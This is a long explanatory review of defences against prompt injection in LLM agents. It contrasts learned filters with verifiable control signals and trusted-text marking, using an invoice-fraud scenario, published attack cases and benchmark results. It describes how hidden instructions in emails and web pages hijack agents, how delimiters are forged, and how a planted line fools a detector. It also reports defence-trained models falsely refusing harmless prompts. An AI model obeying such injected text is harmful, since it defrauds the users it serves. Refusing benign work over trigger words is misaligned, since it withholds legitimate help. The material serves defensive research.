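# Verifiable control signals and learned filters as defences against prompt injection

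## How prompt injection works and the two kinds of defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models work by continuing the text they receive. In an attack, an outsider supplies some of that text, and the model follows instructions in it that neither the user nor the developer gave. The attack does the most damage in agents, which are systems where a model chooses and issues tool calls. A tool call is a request for other software to do something, such as fetch a page, send an email or move money.

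Defences fall into two broad kinds. A filter, usually a learned model, judges from a text's content whether it is an attack, and blocks or rewrites it if so. A verifiable control signal is a small piece of information about source or permission, such as a signature or a revoked permission, that ordinary code can check without interpreting the text.

### One stream of text

An employee asks an assistant with access to the company's inbox and bank account to find this month's invoice from a supplier and pay it. The assistant follows roughly the loop that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes for such agents. The software gives the model a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and then the employee's request. The model writes a tool call to search the inbox. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the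 emails it finds to the same text, below the request. The model reads everything again and writes the next tool call, perhaps to make the payment, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

One of those emails comes from an attacker, who has hidden a sentence in it that the employee can't see. The sentence instructs any AI that reads the email to send the supplier's money to a different account. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker receives the money.

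Real cases come close to this. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on an invoice email, described by the security company Barracuda, in which a hidden block told a summarising AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. An employee still had to make the transfer, a step that an agent with a payment tool would remove. Sublime Security's product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, lists another report from the same month, about an invoice fraud campaign with injected text aimed at email agents.

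The attack can work because the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers put separators between the system prompt, the request and the emails, but the separators are part of the sequence too. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to this arrangement, in which text from sources with different levels of trust shares one memory and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token to predict.

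Training also contributes to the problem, because developers train models to follow instructions, and an instruction in an email looks much like one in a request. Developers can also train a model to prioritise their words and the user's, but this produces only a tendency, which is weaker than a boundary. The assistant cannot ignore the email either, because it needs the amount, due date and account number in it.

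### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when the software engineer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, discussed experiments by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage that contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain such tricks. Within days, Twitter users did the same to a recruitment startup's bot, which answered any post about remote work, and got it to produce threats. These attacks are direct injections, in which the hostile text arrives through the application's ordinary user input.

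In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts hostile text in content that the system reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page could steer the chatbot while remaining invisible to the person viewing the page. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system, only a way to put text where the system will read it. To attack an email assistant, the attacker only needs to know an email address. The invoice attack is indirect, and most of the work on agents deals with indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with it.

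Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection. The user is the attacker and tries to persuade a model to act against its safety training. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. Willison's test, recorded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

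The terms are still used inconsistently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard threat catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and Sublime Security reserves "indirect" for hidden text meant to mislead an email scanner. The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters when choosing a filter. A jailbreak usually seeks something the model should refuse to anyone, such as dangerous advice. An injected request may be ordinary business, such as paying an invoice into a particular account, and is an attack only because of who wrote it.

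### Two older problems, and where the likeness ends

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website might look up a customer by adding whatever the visitor typed to a command written in the database language SQL. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could then get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank. The database then treats the text only as a value, even if it contains SQL.

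Telephone networks had a similar weakness because they carried control tones on the same channel as voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* describes how, in the 1960s, playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce that tone. AT&T could block particular tricks by changing the tones, making them more complex or trying to keep them secret, but the underlying weakness would remain. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, moved control commands to a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer had any effect.

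Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw a short moral from SQL injection and its relatives: "detection lost and structure won". (They treat the telephone story as an analogy only, and make no claim about why engineers designed the new system.)

Willison first hoped that prompt injection could be fixed the way SQL injection was, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such fields, and text in the data field could still hijack it. By April 2023 Willison had added a note saying that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model architectures of the time. A database can separate commands from values because its parser applies SQL's grammar, but natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. "Payments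 now go to the new account" may be a report or an order, depending on who writes it and to whom, and researchers have measured how unreliably models tell the two apart. The Schneier essay adds that much of a model's usefulness comes from letting data change what it does.

David C goes further and calls the SQL comparison dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. He proposes comparing prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a program into using its special privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. His argument is based on how present models work and does not rule out a better architecture, which the Schneier essay predicts somebody will find one day.

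Part of the telephone fix still applies to agents, because an agent is more than its model. A tool call that moves money names a function, an amount and an account in separate fields, so ordinary code can parse the call and refuse it. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues describe prompt injection in agents as an authorisation problem, whereas earlier defences treated it as a content problem.

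### What each defence asks its owner to trust

Anyone who relies on a filter trusts a judgement about text that the attacker wrote. In the invoice case, the filter has to distinguish a fraudulent notice of new bank details from a real one, since suppliers do change banks. It also has to be right about wordings that nobody has used before. If the filter is a language model, the attacker can write instructions for it too. Willison's 2022 post includes an example by Marco Buono in which a planted line causes a detector to report that no attack took place. One advantage of a filter is that its owner can put it in front of an existing system without first listing every action the system may take.

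A verifiable control signal shifts trust to the code around the model and the people who set it up. The payment tool might refuse any account missing from the company's supplier register, regardless of the email's contents or the model's output. A more persuasive email would not get an attacker past that check, but an error in the signal might. A signature proves who sent an email, but not that the bank details in it are correct. A provenance label, which records where a piece of data came from and who may see it, can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes an outsider's text into a request, so that the system treats it as the user's own words. They also point to FIDES, a system for tracking such labels, whose deployed version treats unlabelled data as trusted.

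Defences also differ in where the check takes place. In terms borrowed from telephone engineering, an in-band defence works inside the text stream or the model under attack, while an out-of-band defence works in separate code that the attacker's text cannot reach. Narisetty and colleagues count filters as in-band. A control signal can be either. If a runtime monitor (code through which every tool call must pass) reads a provenance label and blocks the payment, the defence is out-of-band. If the developer instead writes the same label into the prompt, the defence is in-band and protects the company only to the extent that the model follows the label.

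### The attacker, and how researchers keep score

People often disagree about whether a defence works because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues spell out the threat model now standard for agents. The attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defence work, and can adapt an attack to them. The attacker does not control the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) or the code that enforces the rules. The system prompt counts as trusted, and so does the user's request, with the caveat about pasted text. Everything else is untrusted: web pages, files, emails, tool results, saved memory and the output of other agents. In the invoice case, the attacker can send the company any email and may have bought the same assistant to practise on, but cannot edit the payment software. Poisoned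 training data mostly falls outside this threat model, although Wang and colleagues count it as a third route of attack.

Three measures recur. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. A false positive is a piece of harmless text, or a harmless action, that a defence blocks. None of them means much alone, since an assistant that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero but cannot pay legitimate invoices. Small rates also add up. If each hostile email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless mail blocks ten of every thousand harmless messages. A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak agent that follows the injected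 instructions but fails to complete the attacker's task.

That last effect turned up in tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the published figures. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. In one banking case, much like the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent elsewhere. The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write. Ordinary code then inspects the accounts, inboxes and calendars to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed, because a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same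 injection. The benchmark reports utility without attacks, utility under attack, and the rate at which the attacker's goal is achieved.

Debenedetti and colleagues meant others to add new attacks to AgentDojo, including adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the particular defence in place. Narisetty and colleagues object that most developers of out-of-band defences have instead used it as a static benchmark, reporting results on a fixed set of attacks that predate the defence. AgentDojo remains in wide use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of task and attack in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defence that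 discards every outside instruction will therefore lose utility on AgentDyn.

Researchers and engineers hold four positions on what to build. Advocates of filters hold that learned models can recognise most attacks, including in open-ended work for which nobody could write the rules in advance. Advocates of marking want trusted text to carry a mark that an attacker cannot forge, and models to be trained to follow instructions only from that text. Advocates of out-of-band control would keep untrusted text, such as an email, away from the planner (the model that decides which steps to take) or put fixed checks on the planner's tool calls, so that safety does not depend on how a model interprets that text. Advocates of layering would combine these defences, expecting each to stop some attacks that the others miss.

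## The case for filters that recognise attacks

The company in the invoice example could put a filter in front of its assistant without changing the assistant. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, compare this with two alternatives. Rebuilding an agent around security takes developers significant work, and they argue that the resulting designs suit only a narrow range of tasks. Retraining the model to ignore injected instructions requires access to its weights, which customers of a commercial model don't have. A filter can work with any model because it changes only the text the model receives.

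Filters are also quick to update. The filter in *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is an off-the-shelf language model with a carefully written prompt. A developer who hears about a new attack could edit that prompt the same day. Switching to a better model should also improve the filter, with little further engineering.

A filter can also catch harms that any check on tool calls would miss. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) gives the example of an assistant that emails someone the user has named. A fixed policy might check that the user chose the recipient and that the recipient may read the contents, but the email would still pass if an injected instruction added a phishing advertisement to the body. Some attacks need no tool call. A job applicant can hide text in a CV that tells the model to recommend them, and a web page can make an AI search summary send readers to a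 malicious site. In these cases ordinary code has no payment or email to block, but a filter that reads the CV or the page might detect the attack.

### Classifiers and judges

The simplest learned filter is a small classifier that labels a passage of text benign or malicious. Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard all work this way. Developers fine-tune a small pretrained language model, such as DeBERTa, on labelled examples. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained their classifier on 61,089 harmless passages and 15,666 injections, including some that they generated in formats that public datasets neglect, such as CSV files. It took about 15 milliseconds per input, while GPT-4o took almost eight seconds.

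In Li and Liu's own test on public collections of harmless and hostile text, the classifier caught 77.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless inputs. The test measured a miss rate of 22.6% but not an attack success rate, because it involved no agent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published the work as *PIGuard*, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* lists PIGuard as the renamed successor.

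A general-purpose language model can act as a judge without special training. In PromptArmor, the judge checks each tool result for an injected instruction before the agent reads it. If the judge finds one, it copies out the instruction, and ordinary code deletes the matching passage, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent then continues with the remaining text. The judge can also compare the text with the user's task, which helps when an injected request looks harmless on its own.

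Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's 629 security cases, with GPT-4.1 running the agent. They tried four styles of attack and counted the attacker as successful if any of the four worked. They reported an attack success rate of 54.5% without a defence and zero with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. With the defence, the agent also completed 72.0% of user tasks under attack, up from 64.3%, because it could continue once the injection was removed.

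These findings depend heavily on the judge and its prompt. GPT-3.5 initially missed 60% of contaminated results. After the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its prompt, it missed 16% and wrongly flagged 11% of clean results. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it answered without reasoning first.

GPT-4.1 can spot injections that it would obey as an agent. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in tests of fifteen models on web pages containing attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, that model flagged the same page as an attack when asked separately. This supports using a separate judge, even one built on the same model as the agent.

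AgentWatcher is designed to make attacks easier to recognise when the agent has read a lot of text. When the agent proposes an action, the filter uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, to find the passages that probably led to it. A monitor model then receives those passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules, and gives a short reason and a verdict. Under one rule, instructions needed for the user's task are not injections. A company could add another that flags any email promoting a product.

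Wang, Zou and colleagues report that, in their own AgentDojo tests, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to 1% for one style of attack and to zero for another. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of tasks with the filter and 73% without it. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attack success fell from 31% to 2%.

### Removing the attack and keeping the document

Blocking an entire email because of one hidden sentence can stop the employee's task, just as an attack would. A sanitiser removes the suspect passage and passes on the rest. PromptArmor does this with a general-purpose judge, whereas DataFilter is a smaller model that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained to rewrite documents.

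A filter that deletes every command could remove text the user needs, such as a to-do list in an AgentDojo email. DataFilter therefore receives the user's request along with the document, and removes only instructions unrelated to the request. It is trained on contaminated documents paired with cleaned versions, and also on harmless documents so that it learns what to leave alone.

The developers tested DataFilter on three benchmarks, taking the most successful attack style on each. Average attack success fell from over 40% to 2.2%, and average utility fell by about one percentage point. A sanitiser doesn't give a yes or no answer, so the loss of utility stands in for a false positive rate. The developers didn't test attacks that use an algorithm to optimise the wording, and they accept that the most sophisticated attacks may get through.

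Soft Instruction Control, described in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), is more aggressive. It adds a harmless instruction to each tool result, then has a model mask, rephrase or remove every instruction in the result. If the added instruction survives, an attacker may have interfered with the rewriting, so the agent stops. Otherwise, a model checks the rewritten text for remaining instructions, and can check it again in smaller pieces. The agent stops if the model finds any.

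In the developers' comparison using GPT-4o, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against the filter, although the developers put the worst-case success rate for an attacker who adapts at 15%. Without an attack, the agent completed 56% of tasks with this filter, compared with 70% with MELON (a filter described below) and 79% with PromptGuard. Many of the remaining false positives came from polite phrases such as "please note that", which resemble instructions.

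### Probes and behavioural tests

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token. They reasoned that the activations of a model trained to follow instructions probably encode whether a text contains an instruction.

PIShield passes an email through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and takes the activations for the last token, which draw on everything before it. A logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each activation, turns them into a probability of an attack, and the filter flags the email if that probability is above 0.5. The researchers trained the formula on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 with added instructions, and chose the model layer that worked best on held-out examples. In their own tests, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts across six datasets and missed 1.4%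 of attacks across eight. They measured only detection, so they don't report an attack success rate.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, object to blocking every injection, even a correctly identified one. Current models resist many injections, so a filter that rejects every contaminated email also rejects work that the model would have done properly. BASIS uses attention weights to predict whether the model would obey. For each attention head, a part of the model that distributes attention over earlier tokens, it calculates

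ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

Here S_ins is the attention on the developer's instructions, S_data is the attention on the untrusted text, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is near 1 when the head attends mostly to the instructions and near 0 when it attends mostly to the untrusted text. One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present, and another estimates whether the model would follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both answers are yes.

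The researchers also define FPR-S, the share of injections the model would have resisted that the filter blocks anyway. They report that BASIS lowers FPR-S substantially across six open models while detecting nearly all injections. However, BASIS needs access to the attention weights of the model it protects, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it.

Other filters look for a change in a model's behaviour. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that tells a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the email. If the model fails to return the key, something in the email probably overrode the instruction, and the filter raises an alarm. The researchers trained this model to be unusually easy to hijack, so that even a weak injection would make it fail. The training alternated between rewriting injections to escape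 detection and retraining the model to detect them.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven ordinary tasks, with nine attacker tasks, nine existing attack methods and six language models. Its false positive rate was close to zero, and it missed at most 7% of attacks. It worked less well when the attacker wanted the model to do the same task but get the wrong result, such as marking spam as harmless in a spam filter. An attacker can cause that error without giving any instruction, so nothing competes with the request for the key. A false account number stated as plain fact might escape detection for the same reason.

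*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one that normally needs no tools but keeping the emails and other tool results. If an email tells the agent to transfer money, both runs may attempt the same transfer. Since the second run didn't include the user's request, the instruction probably came from the email.

MELON saves the tool calls from the second run and raises an alarm if a call in the real run is similar enough to one of them. It keeps all of them because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's. A tool call in the second run does not raise an alarm by itself, because many injections fail to divert the real run. In the developers' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, MELON combined with a prompt-based defence cut attack success to 0.32% and kept utility at 68.7%. But MELON compares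 only tool calls, so it would miss an attack that merely biases a summary.

### The same filters in other people's tests

Filters usually do well in their developers' tests, but the results can differ greatly when someone else tests them. Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with several rival filters.

| Filter | Developers' own test | Zou and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | missed 0.1%, wrongly flagged 0.6% | missed 45.9%, wrongly flagged 1.3% |
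| DataSentinel | missed at most 7%, wrongly flagged about 0% | missed 10.4%, wrongly flagged 33.6% |
| InjecGuard | missed 22.6%, wrongly flagged 14.3% | missed 66.3%, wrongly flagged 8.2% |

The tests used different attacks and documents, and PromptArmor's results also vary with the judge. Text length seems to affect DataSentinel, which flagged every clean document in two collections of long texts. On AgentDojo, however, Shi and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged almost nothing but missed 49% of contaminated results. PromptArmor let through 14% to 15% of AgentDojo attacks in the AgentWatcher comparison, but its developers had reported a rate of zero.

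According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), classifiers that report false positive rates below 1% often get them on test data drawn from the same source as their training data. The developers' results show that filters can separate attacks from harmless text under particular conditions. However, a company's own email is likely to differ from the test data, so a buyer can't assume the same rates.

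### False alarms when attacks are rare

A low false positive rate can still produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose that a filter checks a million documents a day, of which ten are malicious. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless documents, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. It can catch at most ten attacks, so even a filter that misses nothing is right in only about one alarm in a thousand:

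10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Catching more attacks can't fix this, because there are only ten to catch. Shi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.07% for PromptArmor with GPT-4o as the judge. At that rate, the filter would still raise about 700 false alarms a day. For half of its alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless document in 100,000.

The harm from false alarms depends on how they are handled. If an employee spends a minute on each, 10,000 alarms take about 167 hours of work a day. If the filter blocks flagged documents automatically, it withholds 10,000 legitimate ones. A sanitiser may do less damage, since it might remove only an unimportant sentence from each. Liu and colleagues warn that users may eventually abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms.

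Chen and colleagues found many false alarms on real web pages while building BrowseSafe++. They collected about 1.09 million distinct pages that a browser agent had visited and that either a language-model classifier or a list of suspicious patterns had flagged. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained a real attempt to redirect an agent, and only 5.3% of pages received the required four votes out of six. The classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages. Even if all the confirmed attacks were among them, roughly nine in ten of the classifier's alarms were false by this standard.

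### Measuring over-blocking

Filters often flag harmless text that resembles an attack. A programmer might ask whether it's safe to ignore a warning, and "ignore" is a common word in injections. Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this problem. They listed words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, then narrowed the list with the help of a language model and three human reviewers. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. After further checks, the test had 339 sentences, 113 for each number of words.

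PromptGuard wrongly flagged 99% of the sentences in NotInject, and Protect AI's detector flagged 43%. InjecGuard flagged 13%, about the same as GPT-4o. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter from Meta, flagged almost none, but it caught only 28% of real attacks in the researchers' other tests. Since every sentence in NotInject contains a trigger word, these filters would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary email.

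InjecGuard's result comes from an extra training step. Li and Liu fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, then added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. This raised its accuracy on NotInject from 64% to 87%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test.

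The underlying weakness also affects models that are themselves trained to resist attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a single trigger token to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%. Moving a harmless task to the end of the prompt raised rejections from below 10% to as much as 90%.

Some newer safety filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for LLaDA-Guard, while the Granite filter flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But these are general safety filters, and Llama Guard 3's result shows that such a filter can score well on NotInject while missing most injections.

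BrowseSafe++ tests filters on whole web pages. It contains 38,675 pairs, each a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a filter can't score well by learning that attacked pages tend to cover certain topics or use certain layouts. About 32,000 of the injections come from real websites, though the researchers rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. They tested 16 models as judges, and their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 9,175 of the pairs. The table gives results for several of them on the HTML version of the pages. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the accuracy and false positive rates that Chen and colleagues report.

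| Detector | Clean pages wrongly flagged | Attacks caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11% |

Even strong general-purpose models wrongly flagged many pages, far more than PromptArmor's judges did on AgentDojo. Real web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, which may explain much of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms, but it missed about one attack in five.

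BrowseSafe-Guard did better on both measures with only 0.8 billion parameters. Its training rewarded it for labelling pages correctly and for scoring each attacked page higher than its clean twin. It cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. However, its training pages came from the same benchmark as the test pages, which gave it an advantage over models that had never seen the collection. Its false positive rate on HTML pages was 1.35%, which would still produce about 13,500 false alarms for every million clean pages. The rate rose to 7.4% when the researchers converted the pages to Markdown, a simpler text format. All these results are for fixed attacks, and attackers who revised their injections after each failure had far more success against the agents in the same study.

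## The case for marking trusted text inside the prompt

A filter has to detect whether a sentence in the supplier's email is an attack. Marking is meant to make this unnecessary. The software that builds the prompt fetched the email itself, so it has a record of where each piece of text came from. If it could mark each piece's source in a way that outsiders cannot fake, and the model followed instructions only in text marked as the employee's, the hidden sentence would have no effect, whatever the attacker wrote.

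An injected request may read like ordinary business, so its wording often can't show whether to trust it. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to find login credentials as part of a system check. This could be a step in a company's own workflow or an attacker's addition, and only its source distinguishes the two. Marking trusted text also leaves an email in the prompt, so the assistant can still read details such as an amount and a due date.

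Marking trusted text works only if outsiders cannot forge the mark and the model acts on it. Developers have made much more progress on preventing forgery than on getting models to obey the mark.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest mark is a pair of delimiters around the email, with an instruction in the system prompt to obey nothing between them. An attacker who learns the delimiters can type them too, making the untrusted block appear to end early. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) therefore advises against delimiters and recommends two stronger forms of spotlighting, its term for this kind of marking. Datamarking puts a special character between the words of the untrusted text, so that the mark runs through the whole email. Encoding rewrites the email in a scheme such as base64, which capable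 models can read directly.

The software can also choose a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, one guess succeeds with probability 1/Nᵏ. Five characters from a set of 30 give odds of about one in 24 million.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarised the documents without a defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, 8% of attacks succeeded against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tasks, but encoding made GPT-3.5 much less accurate, so the researchers recommend encoding only for the most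 capable models.

This test was easy because all the attacks had the same simple goal and counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely. In invoice fraud, the attacker instead wants the assistant to do its job with one number changed. However, the researchers report the same trend under a looser count that included any sign of influence.

Spotlighting's developers compare it to telephone control tones at frequencies that speech doesn't use. Those frequencies prevented accidental interference, but callers could still imitate the tones. *RAISED* (2026), a study of another defence, still uses the delimiter version of spotlighting for comparison. Published figures for "spotlighting" may therefore describe the version that its developers reject.

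### Reserved tokens and training

An outsider can type a delimiter made of ordinary characters, but a reserved token is harder to imitate because it is an entry in the model's vocabulary that only the application's code may insert. The code also removes any copies of the token from incoming text. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reserved tokens to divide the prompt into an instruction part and a data part. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples that include instructions planted in the data part, where the target output is always an answer to the real instruction only.

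SecAlign, by an overlapping team, changes the training by using preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each contaminated input, the developers prepare one answer that does the user's task and one that does the attacker's. Training then makes the user's answer more likely and the attacker's less likely. Meta SecAlign applies this method to openly released Llama models and gives untrusted input its own role in the conversation format.

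Training matters at least as much as the tokens. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models with special boundary tokens and a prompt that explained them, but without examples of attacks. On a benchmark based on StruQ, about 45% of attacks still succeeded.

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) notes that StruQ is hard to use with closed models because its training needs access to the weights. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal for securing agents, objects that developers must repeat the training as attacks change. Both objections are weaker if the model's provider does the training, since every customer then benefits.

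### Ranking the sources

Providers already train their models in a related way. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second and text from tools third. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes the hierarchy as a rule about which instruction prevails when two conflict. OpenAI's researchers generated such conflicts and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), GPT-5's system card describes a similar chain of command, although recent evaluations have found such boundaries brittle.

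*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data strengthen the effect, because they include many conversations in which the assistant follows the system prompt. This makes labelling mistakes more harmful, since the model's training gives an outsider's text more influence if software labels it with a privileged role.

A hierarchy is more permissive than StruQ. A model trained with StruQ should ignore every instruction in the data part, while a model trained on a hierarchy may follow a low-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with anything above it. That helps when the employee asks the assistant to work through a to-do list in an email, but less so when an email adds a step that the employee never mentioned. Someone still has to interpret the extra step and the request to decide whether they conflict.

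Newer versions have more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows any number of levels. The many-tier design puts numbered privilege tags around passages, so a single message can contain text at different levels. But those tags are ordinary text, so the application would have to remove any that arrived in an email.

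### Marks in the model's input representation

A model first looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The word "pay" normally has the same embedding in the employee's request as in the supplier's email, so the model has to use context to tell them apart. Some designs change the embedding according to the source of the text. The application supplies the source separately, so an attacker can't change the source by typing something in the text.

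Instructional segment embeddings, or ISE, add a learned list of numbers for each role. ASIDE instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and inputs, again with no attacks.

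The table compares ASIDE with the same models trained with boundary tokens. The figures are average attack success rates across the six models.

| Test | Boundary tokens | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, attacks in text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

ASIDE improved on boundary tokens in every test, while ISE made almost no difference. Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the StruQ tests, 8% of attacks succeeded against Qwen 3 8B with ASIDE, but 41% to 47% succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B.

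The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the Llama model's internal activations whether a token belonged to an instruction or to data. With ASIDE, the classifier was right every time, starting from the embeddings. The model therefore had complete information about which text was data, but it still followed many of the instructions in that text.

The mark had some influence, since the model followed injected words almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave those words instruction embeddings. Training on examples of attacks might increase that influence, but the researchers left such examples out to isolate the effect of the rotation. They tested only single exchanges, on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

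### Secret marks

Customers who can't retrain a model can put a secret in the prompt. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaces sensitive commands in the user's request with a secret, made-up word. A first model, which receives only the user's text, replaces "delete" in "delete this file" with the secret word. A second model issues the real deletion command only when it receives that word. An email that contains the ordinary word "delete" produces an invalid command, which the application ignores. Suo calls the replacement a signature, but it involves no cryptography and works more like a password.

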